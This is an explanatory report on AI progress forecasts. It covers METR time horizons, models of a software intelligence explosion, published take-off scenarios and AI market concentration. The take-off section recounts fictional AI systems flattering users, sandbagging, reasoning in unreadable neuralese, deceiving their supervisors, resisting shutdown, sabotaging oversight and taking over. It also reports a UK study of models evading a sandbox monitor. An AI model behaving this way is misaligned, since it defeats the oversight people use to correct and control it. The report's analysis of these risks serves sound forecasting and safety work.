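METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then fits a curve to each model's results, in which the probability of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the two hours are how long the task takes a skilled person.

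Hobbs and colleagues start their software extrapolation from GPT-5, released in August 2025, which could complete 26-minute tasks with 80% success. If this time horizon doubles every seven months, it will double 64 ÷ 7 = 9.1 times in the 64 months to the end of 2030, reaching 26 × 2^9.1, or about 14,700 minutes (245 hours, or six working weeks). The table applies the rules for all four OECD trajectories to the same starting point.

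| Trajectory | Rule | 80% time horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 value | 52 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 14 hours |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | About 245 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Beyond the OECD's limit of one month |

Small changes in the doubling time greatly change the projection for the end of 2030. A constant doubling time of 10 months gives 37 hours, 12 months gives 17 hours, and 14 months gives 10 hours. A funding freeze in 2025 that halved the pace of progress, as in the rough calculation above, would have lengthened the doubling time from seven months to about 13, putting progress close to the "slows" trajectory.

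The OECD counts a "day" as 24 hours of work and a "month" as 730 hours, which would take a full-time employee more than four months. The paper's text gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, but one of its tables correctly gives 137. METR's figure was 2 hours and 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform*, and 217 seems to be a misreading of it.

### Measurements since August 2025

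METR's 12-hour figure for February 2026 is the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. A rise from 137 minutes to 12 hours in six months implies a doubling every two and a half months, but METR changed its test in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the newer version as the same method with more tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives GPT-5 about three hours rather than 137 minutes, so a fairer comparison is a rise from three hours to 12, or a doubling every three months.

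Even this speed-up is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Had time horizons doubled every seven months, they would have grown from GPT-5's three hours to 5.4 hours, which is just inside that interval. The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Most tasks in the original set had taken people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026), and the newest models failed few tasks even in the larger set.

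*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reported that the estimate had reached about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by May. The November update added much longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months. If GPT-5's 80% horizon grew at that rate from August 2025 to the end of 2030, it would reach about 14 years of full-time work. This result mainly shows that such extrapolations are unreliable over five years.

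Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated progress in 2023 and 2024, when horizons rose through the 2-to-30-minute range, but not the growth since GPT-5. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size, so nobody can use one to show that progress is exponential or has stalled. His objection seriously weakens claims that progress has slowed, but it matters less for claims of a complete halt, which would look flat on any scale that captured the relevant abilities.

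Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few punish mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar. On METR's own curve, Mythos Preview's horizon falls from 16 hours at 50% success to 4 hours at 80%. The odds of success rise from even to four to one when the task is a quarter as long. If the odds stay inversely proportional to task length, the horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% success and 10 minutes at 99%, but nobody has tested whether the pattern holds that far.

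The writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest case against the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because he uses data from inside AI companies. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real research tasks only when they would take people no more than about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations implied.

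OpenAI's results at lower success rates look less like a plateau. In March 2026, its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 46% of these and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Together with Naam's analysis, this suggests that AI is succeeding at harder work more often but is slower to become dependable.

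### Slow adoption without a plateau

Many people who expect AI to change the world slowly don't expect its capabilities to stall. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They treat inventing new methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society as separate stages. Different factors limit how fast each stage can move, and a better model removes only some of those limits.

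Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned buildings and reorganised work around many small motors. AI may need similar changes, and organisations cannot learn how to make them from a model's test scores alone. Where errors can kill people or ruin a company, organisations also need time to find out how a system fails. On this view, AI could still take decades to transform hospitals or courts, even if the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every few months.

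The evidence on adoption is mixed. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. But people can use a chatbot every week without reorganising their work around it. Hobbs and colleagues cite trials in which AI tools made programmers 26% to 30% more productive or faster, and another trial in which the tools made experienced developers about 20% slower, though the developers believed they had sped up.

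Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the weak results on METR's open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, and he welcomed the move towards more creative tests. The results fit the essay's argument, since managers find it hard to delegate work that is hard to grade. The argument is weakest when applied to the AI industry, because AI companies can adopt their own models without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled in speed. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold back AI companies mainly by reducing their income.

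### The plateau that remains possible

AI has already gone further in mathematics than the slower scenarios allowed for. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, and a computer checked every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. In the OECD's "stalls" trajectory, by contrast, AI can do only some university-level mathematics in 2030. The lowest level on the Government Office for Science's capability scale for 2030 is systems that support discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs on their own.

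A defender of the Plateau scenario could reply that proofs are ideal for reinforcement learning because a computer can check them. In one OECD variation, "AI as a Narrow Tool", theorem provers improve while general progress stalls. The results therefore rule out a low limit on AI's mathematical reasoning, but AI could still level off in work that depends on judgement.

A general halt at the level of 2025 is no longer possible. In the OECD's "stalls" trajectory for software, the length of task that AI can complete half the time levels off at between four and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed that in the month the paper came out. In the "slows" trajectory, this 50% horizon reaches roughly 60 hours in mid-2030. That is about two doublings from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in spring 2026, so the doubling time would have to lengthen to around two years. A funding freeze that halved the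 pace would not slow progress that much unless it coincided with something else, such as a serious shortage of chips or a failure to find better algorithms.

The timing in Slow Burn and Open Frontier looks more plausible, with rapid progress continuing for another year or two before limits on investment, electricity or chips slow it. Progress could also plateau unevenly, with AI still improving at mathematics and code but remaining unreliable at choosing research directions or handling sensitive decisions. Either slowdown would begin with systems that already complete software tasks lasting more than a working day about half the time. The Government Office for Science expects companies to keep finding new uses for such systems even if the models improve slowly. It also warns that AI could cause serious harm through cyberattacks without becoming far more capable.

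## What would make AI progress take off?

AI companies can use each model to help build the next one, so progress could speed up instead of levelling off. A take-off would begin if AI did most of the research and each improvement made further research faster. Whether this happens depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and on how much of the work consists of experiments that extra researchers can't speed up. The published scenarios largely agree on how a take-off would start, but they end very differently, mainly because they make different assumptions about alignment.

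### The feedback loop

AI systems suggest ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. Their discoveries make AI more capable or reduce the computing power it needs, so a company can run better or more AI researchers on the same chips. These AI researchers make the next discovery sooner, and the cycle repeats.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They held the stock of chips constant to see whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. They define software as everything except hardware, including training methods, data and the programs that turn a model into an agent. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work.

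Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the same chips can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so the AI workforce could be huge from the start. But the first AI that can do all the research might take thousands of times as long as a human expert to do the same work. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software made them more efficient.

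Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster.

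The general condition uses r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software is then proportional to effort raised to the power r, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. The AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
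|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Taken literally, the model predicts infinite progress in a finite time whenever r exceeds 1, though physical limits would stop it first. But the acceleration may not feel sudden. With r = 1.2, the model reaches that point in about nine years if the first doubling takes 12 months, or about nine months if it takes one month.

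The starting speed therefore matters a great deal. Eth and Davidson estimate that software was doubling about every six months in early 2025 and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. Even with r = 0.7, a first doubling of one month would lead to five doublings in about 300 days, a 32-fold improvement. This counts as a fizzle in their model, but governments would still have little time to react. A later model by Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also includes how far software is from its limits and the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel.

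### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate of r for this field is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The median implies that total research effort doubled roughly every year. Forethought also reports Epoch AI's central estimates for other software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

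These figures are rough. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting researchers, and it measured the cost of training image recognition systems, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running AI systems. After also adjusting for the large increase in the supply of chips over the period, Eth and Davidson put r between about 0.5 and 2. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last if r is 0.5, and about 30% less time if r is 2. The historical evidence is therefore consistent with a take-off but does not show that automating research would cause one.

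### Can AI researchers do without more chips?

AI researchers need chips and time to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million excellent researchers but no more chips, many of them might be stuck waiting for their experiments to run. Past progress may also have owed more to growing compute than to growing numbers of researchers. Each new generation of chips let researchers try methods that only work at larger scale, and they could make the easiest discoveries first. With a fixed stock of chips, the easy discoveries would run out.

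A small change to the formula accounts for this objection. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up research by a factor of 2^a, where a is 1 if there are enough chips and less than 1 if there is a shortage. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r = 1.4 and a = 1, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. With the same r but a = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up research by only 41%, and each doubling of software takes 16% longer than the last, so progress slows.

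Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency halves the computing power needed for a useful experiment, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, and the original formula applies again. This argument is convincing for experiments of a fixed size, but less so for ideas whose benefits appear only in the largest models, because a company can't run two training runs at once if each needs all of its chips.

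The dispute depends partly on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which supports Eth and Davidson's view. But it may be easier to predict how a familiar design will scale than whether a new one will work at all. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to choose experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop failing runs early. Some improvements, such as better prompts and agent software, need few large experiments.

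Training also takes time, often months for the largest models. A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times more efficient, the company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. They are less sure about the shortage of compute for experiments. This is the stronger objection because no one has yet seen how fast software improves when compute stops growing.

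If software alone could not sustain a take-off, AI might still sustain one by improving chip technology and then automating chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that these wider feedback loops might start more gradually but could also become very fast. They would involve many industries and countries, while a software-only take-off would probably concentrate power in one company or country.

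### How much AI speeds up research today

In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The 16 participants worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial used models from early 2025, so its result is now weak evidence about the effect of current ones. In METR's follow-up, programmers worked 4% to 20% faster with AI. METR thinks these figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join a study that might stop them from using it.

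Company staff report much larger gains. In surveys at Anthropic, the reported speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. Employees may overestimate the benefit, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did. If they exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the upward trend is still real. But they may have exaggerated more as the models improved and their enthusiasm grew, in which case the surveys overstate the trend.

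Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes that part four times as fast. The week's work then takes 62.5% as long, an overall speed-up of 1.6 times. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which is therefore compatible with a much larger gain in coding. People still do many of the longer research tasks, which agents often fail at.

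AI has clearly begun to speed up its own development, but these figures are weak evidence about r, because a company could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. Evidence that the loop was sustaining itself would be software progress that kept accelerating by more than growth in chips and staff could explain. Outsiders can hardly measure this today, so Forethought recommends that companies track their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties.

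### The storyline of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project built *AI 2027* around this loop. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain makes its model Agent-1 especially good at AI research and uses each model to develop the next. The table shows how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI, and how well each model is aligned.

| Date | Model | Speed-up | Alignment |
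|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5× | Often flatters its users |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3× | Mostly aligned |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4×, rising to 10× by June | Misaligned, but does not plot against OpenBrain |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50× | Works against OpenBrain in secret |

In the story, a serious shortage of compute slows progress. In September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to 15 million researchers who are each better than any human, yet algorithms improve only about 50 times faster. Overall AI progress speeds up less because the supply of chips still grows at its usual pace. In June, for example, algorithms improve ten times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster. The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster than in their story.

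OpenBrain tries to train its models to be honest, but it can tell honest answers from merely convincing ones only in fields where it can check them. Elsewhere, the training rewards answers that look good. Agent-3 learns to flatter people and hide its failures. Agent-4 gets much more training on long, difficult tasks and develops its own goals, roughly to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down.

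Oversight becomes harder at the same time. From Agent-3 onwards, the models can reason in "neuralese", passing long lists of numbers from one step of thought to the next instead of writing in English. These lists carry far more information than English text, but people can't read them. OpenBrain also relies on Agent-3 to supervise Agent-4, although Agent-4 is much more capable and can make itself look good to its supervisor.

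Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes the copies better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately underperforming. Probes, which detect signs of particular thoughts inside a model, also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover. The human safety team circulates a memo about this evidence, though it doesn't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. A whistleblower leaks the memo, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind.

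In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs later propose a treaty that seems to end an arms build-up but serves their own goals. A joint successor replaces them and, in 2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

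In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and returns to an older model, which it uses to develop new ones that reason in English. Hundreds of alignment researchers join the project. They train many models that turn out to be misaligned, read their reasoning to see what went wrong and change the training accordingly. They have an aligned model in January 2028 and a superintelligence in April. The delay erases OpenBrain's lead over China, but the company pulls ahead again because it has five times as much compute.

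This ending requires a good deal of luck. The warning signs appear before Agent-4 is beyond control, and researchers solve alignment within a few months once they can read the models' thoughts. If that took ten years, a short pause would not be enough. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials is in control, and some of them have imagined taking over the world. The AI Futures Project wrote the ending as its best guess at how people might stay in control, and does not recommend it as a plan.

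### Other versions of take-off

AI progress is slightly slower in Özcan and colleagues' Take-off scenario. By mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but limited compute keeps the overall speed-up to 1.5 times. Companies then train AI on detailed records of past research until it can predict which experiments will succeed. By summer 2028, the leading American and Chinese companies have automated nearly all their research, and their AI agents communicate in a compressed form that people can't read.

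As in *AI 2027*, training rewards flattery, and a small group of researchers becomes suspicious because the models hardly ever break a rule. The models may have learned what their examiners want to see. The company has lie detectors, but it calibrated them on older models that may have been deceptive too. Researchers who raise the issue get poor performance reviews or have to wait for security clearance.

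Very capable AI spreads much more widely in this scenario because both companies release open-weight models. Terrorists use a model stripped of its safeguards to design a virus, and only cancelled flights and a strict lockdown prevent a major outbreak. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations, and human managers only approve the systems' recommendations.

Both endings start from this world. In "The Cognitive Revolution", most AI systems keep acting broadly in people's interest. Many countries introduce a universal basic income, and by 2032 humanity deliberately slows down to decide what future it wants. Even so, people have lost much of their influence, and some AI systems divert resources to mathematics because they have developed a drive to solve hard problems. In "Loss of Control", the systems have only been pretending to act in people's interest. In early 2032 they assassinate dozens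 of leaders, then build a joint successor whose goals are a compromise between their own. The successor leaves people a network of comfortable enclaves, where the population falls to 220 million by 2196.

In *AI 2027*, the ending depends on a committee's decision, so readers can ask what the committee should have done. The ending of Take-off depends instead on what the AI systems do once they have enough power. Nobody in the story can see this in advance, and by 2030 it is too late to find out safely. The more useful decision to examine in Take-off comes in 2027, when the company dismisses its own researchers' doubts.

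The Government Office for Science has one scenario in which automated AI research leads to a take-off and another in which it does not. In Transformation Economy, AI automates much of AI R&D, but shortages of compute and good data cause diminishing returns, and AI systems generally do what their operators intend. In Take-Off, automated research triggers rapid improvement, and the leading system hides goals that it acquired in training. It sabotages work that might limit its autonomy, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. People give it control of critical systems anyway because of competitive pressure. None of the five scenarios combines a take-off with well-aligned AI, so officials cannot use them to separate the effects of very fast progress from those of misalignment.

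*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) describes a much later take-off. The author wrote it in three days as a personal best guess. In the story, companies mainly compete for users until 2032, and users' feedback helps improve their products. The four leading companies' AI revenue reaches about 1% of the world economy in 2028. In 2032, AI becomes better than the best human programmers, and the story splits into different versions of what happens next.

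In the fast branch, AI invents algorithms that learn from very little data, as brains do, and an American company reaches superintelligence within months. The company tries to train the AI to love people but only partly succeeds. The AI keeps humans around because it is fond of them, but drives them out of the solar system about a century later. In the slow branch, AI must learn from experience in the real world, and reaching superintelligence takes about 18 months. China wins by building more robots and chips, and aligns its AI with the Communist Party's values. China takes 95% of the galaxies and gives the other 5% to the rest of the world's population.

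### Alignment and the endings

| Ending | Are the AI systems aligned? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | No | AI kills nearly everyone |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Yes, after OpenBrain starts again from an older model | A small committee controls superintelligence |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Mostly | Great wealth, but people have little influence |
| Loss of Control | No, and their goals conflict | AI rules, and people live in enclaves |
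| Take-Off (Government Office for Science) | No | A misaligned system controls critical systems in 2030 |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast | Partly | AI spares people at first, then displaces them |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow | Yes, with the Chinese leadership | China controls most of the reachable universe |

People fare worst where AI is misaligned, but alignment alone does not guarantee a good outcome. An aligned superintelligence gives enormous power to whoever directs it, whether that is a company, a committee or a government. The fast branch in romeo also ends worse than the slow one, but this doesn't show that speed causes misalignment, because the author chose both outcomes. There is still good reason to expect a connection, because if a year of progress takes a week, researchers have far less time to find and repair a fault before the next model arrives.

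The scenarios also depend on whether people can tell that a model is misaligned. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. But it adds that even without neuralese, models might learn to hide messages in harmless-looking text if developers trained them to make their written reasoning look nice.

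In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for testing software), recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

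These tests show that a model with hidden goals like Agent-4's would be harder to catch than earlier models. They measure what models can do when instructed, so they don't show that any model has such goals. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, which OpenBrain's researchers use to fix their models in the slowdown ending.

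## What would leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies?

A few companies could come to dominate advanced AI even without a take-off. In the scenarios where this happens, most businesses need AI, and only a few companies can afford to build the best systems. How much power they gain depends largely on how good the alternatives are, because customers with a good substitute can leave. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the strongest models, but many American businesses were also using Chinese models that anyone can download.

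### Why size helps

A developer pays for training before it sells anything. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. To cover a billion-dollar run, a company with 100 million paying customers would need $10 from each, while a rival with one million customers would need $1,000. The larger company's advantage is smaller than it would be in ordinary software, where an extra user costs almost nothing, because every answer from a model uses time on expensive chips.

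Developers also have to keep spending on new models to outdo each other. This makes it hard for newcomers to compete, but an established company's last model also soon loses its value. If several models are equally good, customers will choose the cheapest, and prices may fall until they cover the cost of running the models but not of training them. Fierce competition can therefore leave only a few companies, as those with less money drop out or merge.

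Limited access to chips could also favour large companies. Nvidia had 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, according to a 2025 figure cited by the Government Office for Science. When chips are scarce, a developer that owns a cloud business or has a long contract with one is likely to get them first. In the Big AI scenario of the Centre for Future Generations, cloud companies respond to high prices by designing their own chips. They no longer depend on Nvidia, but smaller developers still have to rent from the cloud companies.

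In the same scenario, AI companies run short of useful internet text and offer customers deep discounts for sharing records of their work with agents. They train the next agents on these records, so the companies with the most users improve fastest. AI companies also build agents into phones and office software, where people use them without choosing them. Once an agent manages someone's calendar and shopping, switching to another is inconvenient.

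In the Big AI scenario, open-weight models, the main alternative, largely disappear from the American frontier. Investors tell OmniAI, the leading American open-source company, that it is losing money by giving its models away. After a disappointing launch, it starts selling its best models and publishes only smaller, older ones. Then people use open-weight models to make deepfakes of the President, and executives from the big AI companies, including OmniAI, press for restrictions. The executives have a commercial interest in the restrictions, but the danger they describe is real.

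### Why the leaders may not pull away

Rivals can learn a leader's methods. In Big AI, researchers change employers for pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and take algorithmic secrets with them. This keeps three companies roughly level for a time, with two more close behind. Companies can also learn from each other's products, and American agencies accuse Chinese developers of training models on the output of American ones. But only a company with enough chips can use what it learns. Leaks therefore make it harder for one company to win outright, but do little to help a small start-up.

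Open-weight models help customers more directly, provided they are not too far behind the leading models. The Government Office for Science puts the gap at around three months, based on 2025 work by Epoch AI. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has grown.

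In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main example is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September, an American developer reported that it could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That still puts the Zhipu model about five months behind, well within the British estimate.

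Faster progress favours the leading companies even if their rivals stay the same number of months behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a model six months behind can handle tasks 55% as long as the leader's, and a model 18 months behind can handle tasks 17% as long. If it doubles every four months, the figures fall to 35% and 4%. But the Government Office for Science points out that most businesses take so long to adopt a new tool that a three-month gap makes almost no difference to them.

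Cheaper models also limit what the leaders can charge. In November 2026, Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 on the Intelligence Index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The larger Muse Wonder scored 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Low prices leave developers less money for the next training run. In the British scenario Open Frontier, businesses find cheap open-weight models good enough for most purposes, and the valuations of frontier developers fall in 2028, setting off a wider market correction.

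### Big AI and its two endings

In Big AI, agents speed up AI research but cannot do original science. Chinese companies fall more than a year behind because they can't get enough advanced chips. Political disputes and slow permits hold Europe back. By 2028, AI has added about a percentage point to American economic growth, and unemployment is rising.

The Centre has published two versions of this scenario. In the paper by Özcan and colleagues, three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. The version on the Centre's website has five dominant companies and ends differently.

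| Ending | In the paper | On the website |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Economy | Agents do about 40% of cognitive work in the American economy by 2029, and owners of capital gain most | A European company, NimbusAI, competes with the American ones, and open agents are only slightly worse |
| Silicon Blackmail | The EU weakens its planned rules after the companies threaten to leave | The EU refuses to give way, and American companies pause their services there |

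In the paper's Silicon Blackmail scenario, the EU wants to limit how AI companies use training data. The companies warn that they may have to reduce the quality of their services or leave. Large European businesses say this could eliminate millions of jobs, and after months of talks the EU backs down. The companies then use the same threat against American states that want to check hiring and lending systems for bias. The states might all prefer stricter rules, but none wants to be the only one to lose its AI services.

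In both endings on the website, the US restricts open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold is low for the time, since the leading companies in the story expect to use more than a hundred times as much compute by the end of 2027. In The Agent Economy, the EU responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and NimbusAI trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. When one American company carries out its threat to leave, Europeans have an alternative, and the other four companies stay. In Silicon Blackmail, the American order also stops cloud companies abroad from hosting training runs for these open-weight models. Europe has no good substitute, so refusing the companies' demands would do it serious harm.

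In both versions, Chinese models play little role outside China. This is a reasonable guess for a scenario in which export controls leave Chinese developers more than a year behind, but it leaves out the companies that released most of the leading open-weight models in 2026.

### Transformation Economy

In Transformation Economy, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, the market is even more concentrated. By 2030, only two American companies can afford the leading training runs, and some of their competitors have collapsed after losing their customers. Open-weight models are about 18 months behind. The American government influences both companies but owns neither.

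AI is nevertheless cheap for most purposes, and replacing a worker with it costs much less than a salary. Employers automate many office jobs from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find new work. British unemployment rises to recession levels. People with less income spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. Much of the profit goes abroad, partly because Britain has expensive electricity and strict planning rules and has to rent computing power from the rest of Europe.

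A regulator looking only for high prices would find little wrong with this market. Concentration doesn't explain all of the damage, however. In Augmented Growth, another of the British scenarios, AI is equally capable and several American companies lead. Yet unemployment stays stable, mainly because laws, social expectations and limited computing power keep people involved in most work. More AI companies might therefore spread the profits more widely without saving many jobs.

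### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under US merger guidelines. If three companies split 85% of the market equally, each has 28.3%, and together they contribute 3 × 28.3², or about 2,400. The other 15% adds at most 225, if a single company has all of it. Unequal shares among the top three would make the total higher.

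If five companies shared the same 85% equally, they would add only 5 × 17² = 1,445 to the index, and the market would stay below the threshold however the rest was divided. But the Centre's website describes rumours that the five have informally agreed not to compete with each other. Each could then dominate its own part of the market, which an index for the whole market would not show. If the two companies in Transformation Economy together had 95% of the market, the score would be at least 4,500. Nvidia's 92% share gives a score of more than 8,400, so the market for chips is more concentrated than the market for models in any of these stories.

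Figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different companies' models, suggest a much more open market for the models themselves. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on the service in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. (Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model processes.) Closed models together had at most 40%. The figures don't give each company's share, so they can't be used to calculate an index score to compare with the scenarios.

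Shares of spending could differ greatly from shares of tokens, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If closed models cost 8.5 times as much as open ones on average, their 40% of tokens would bring in 85% of the money. At 30 times the price, they would bring in 95%. A few companies can therefore earn nearly all the revenue that pays for new models, even when usage is spread among many competitors.

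OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. The House committees warn that its data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, since companies can run open-weight models on their own computers. But the data leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which probably makes closed models look less popular than they are. The 60% figure is good evidence that developers have real alternatives, but it isn't a reliable measure of the whole market.

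### American companies and Chinese models

The House committees examined three companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Airbnb said its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models and that it used a few Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

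Other evidence suggests that open-weight models are widely used. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models that developers have built or adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family, more than from Meta's and Google's models combined. Chinese open-weight models have also come close to the frontier. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

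The committees' chairmen see Chinese models mainly as a security risk. But they acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, that these models can offer an alternative to relying on a few proprietary providers.

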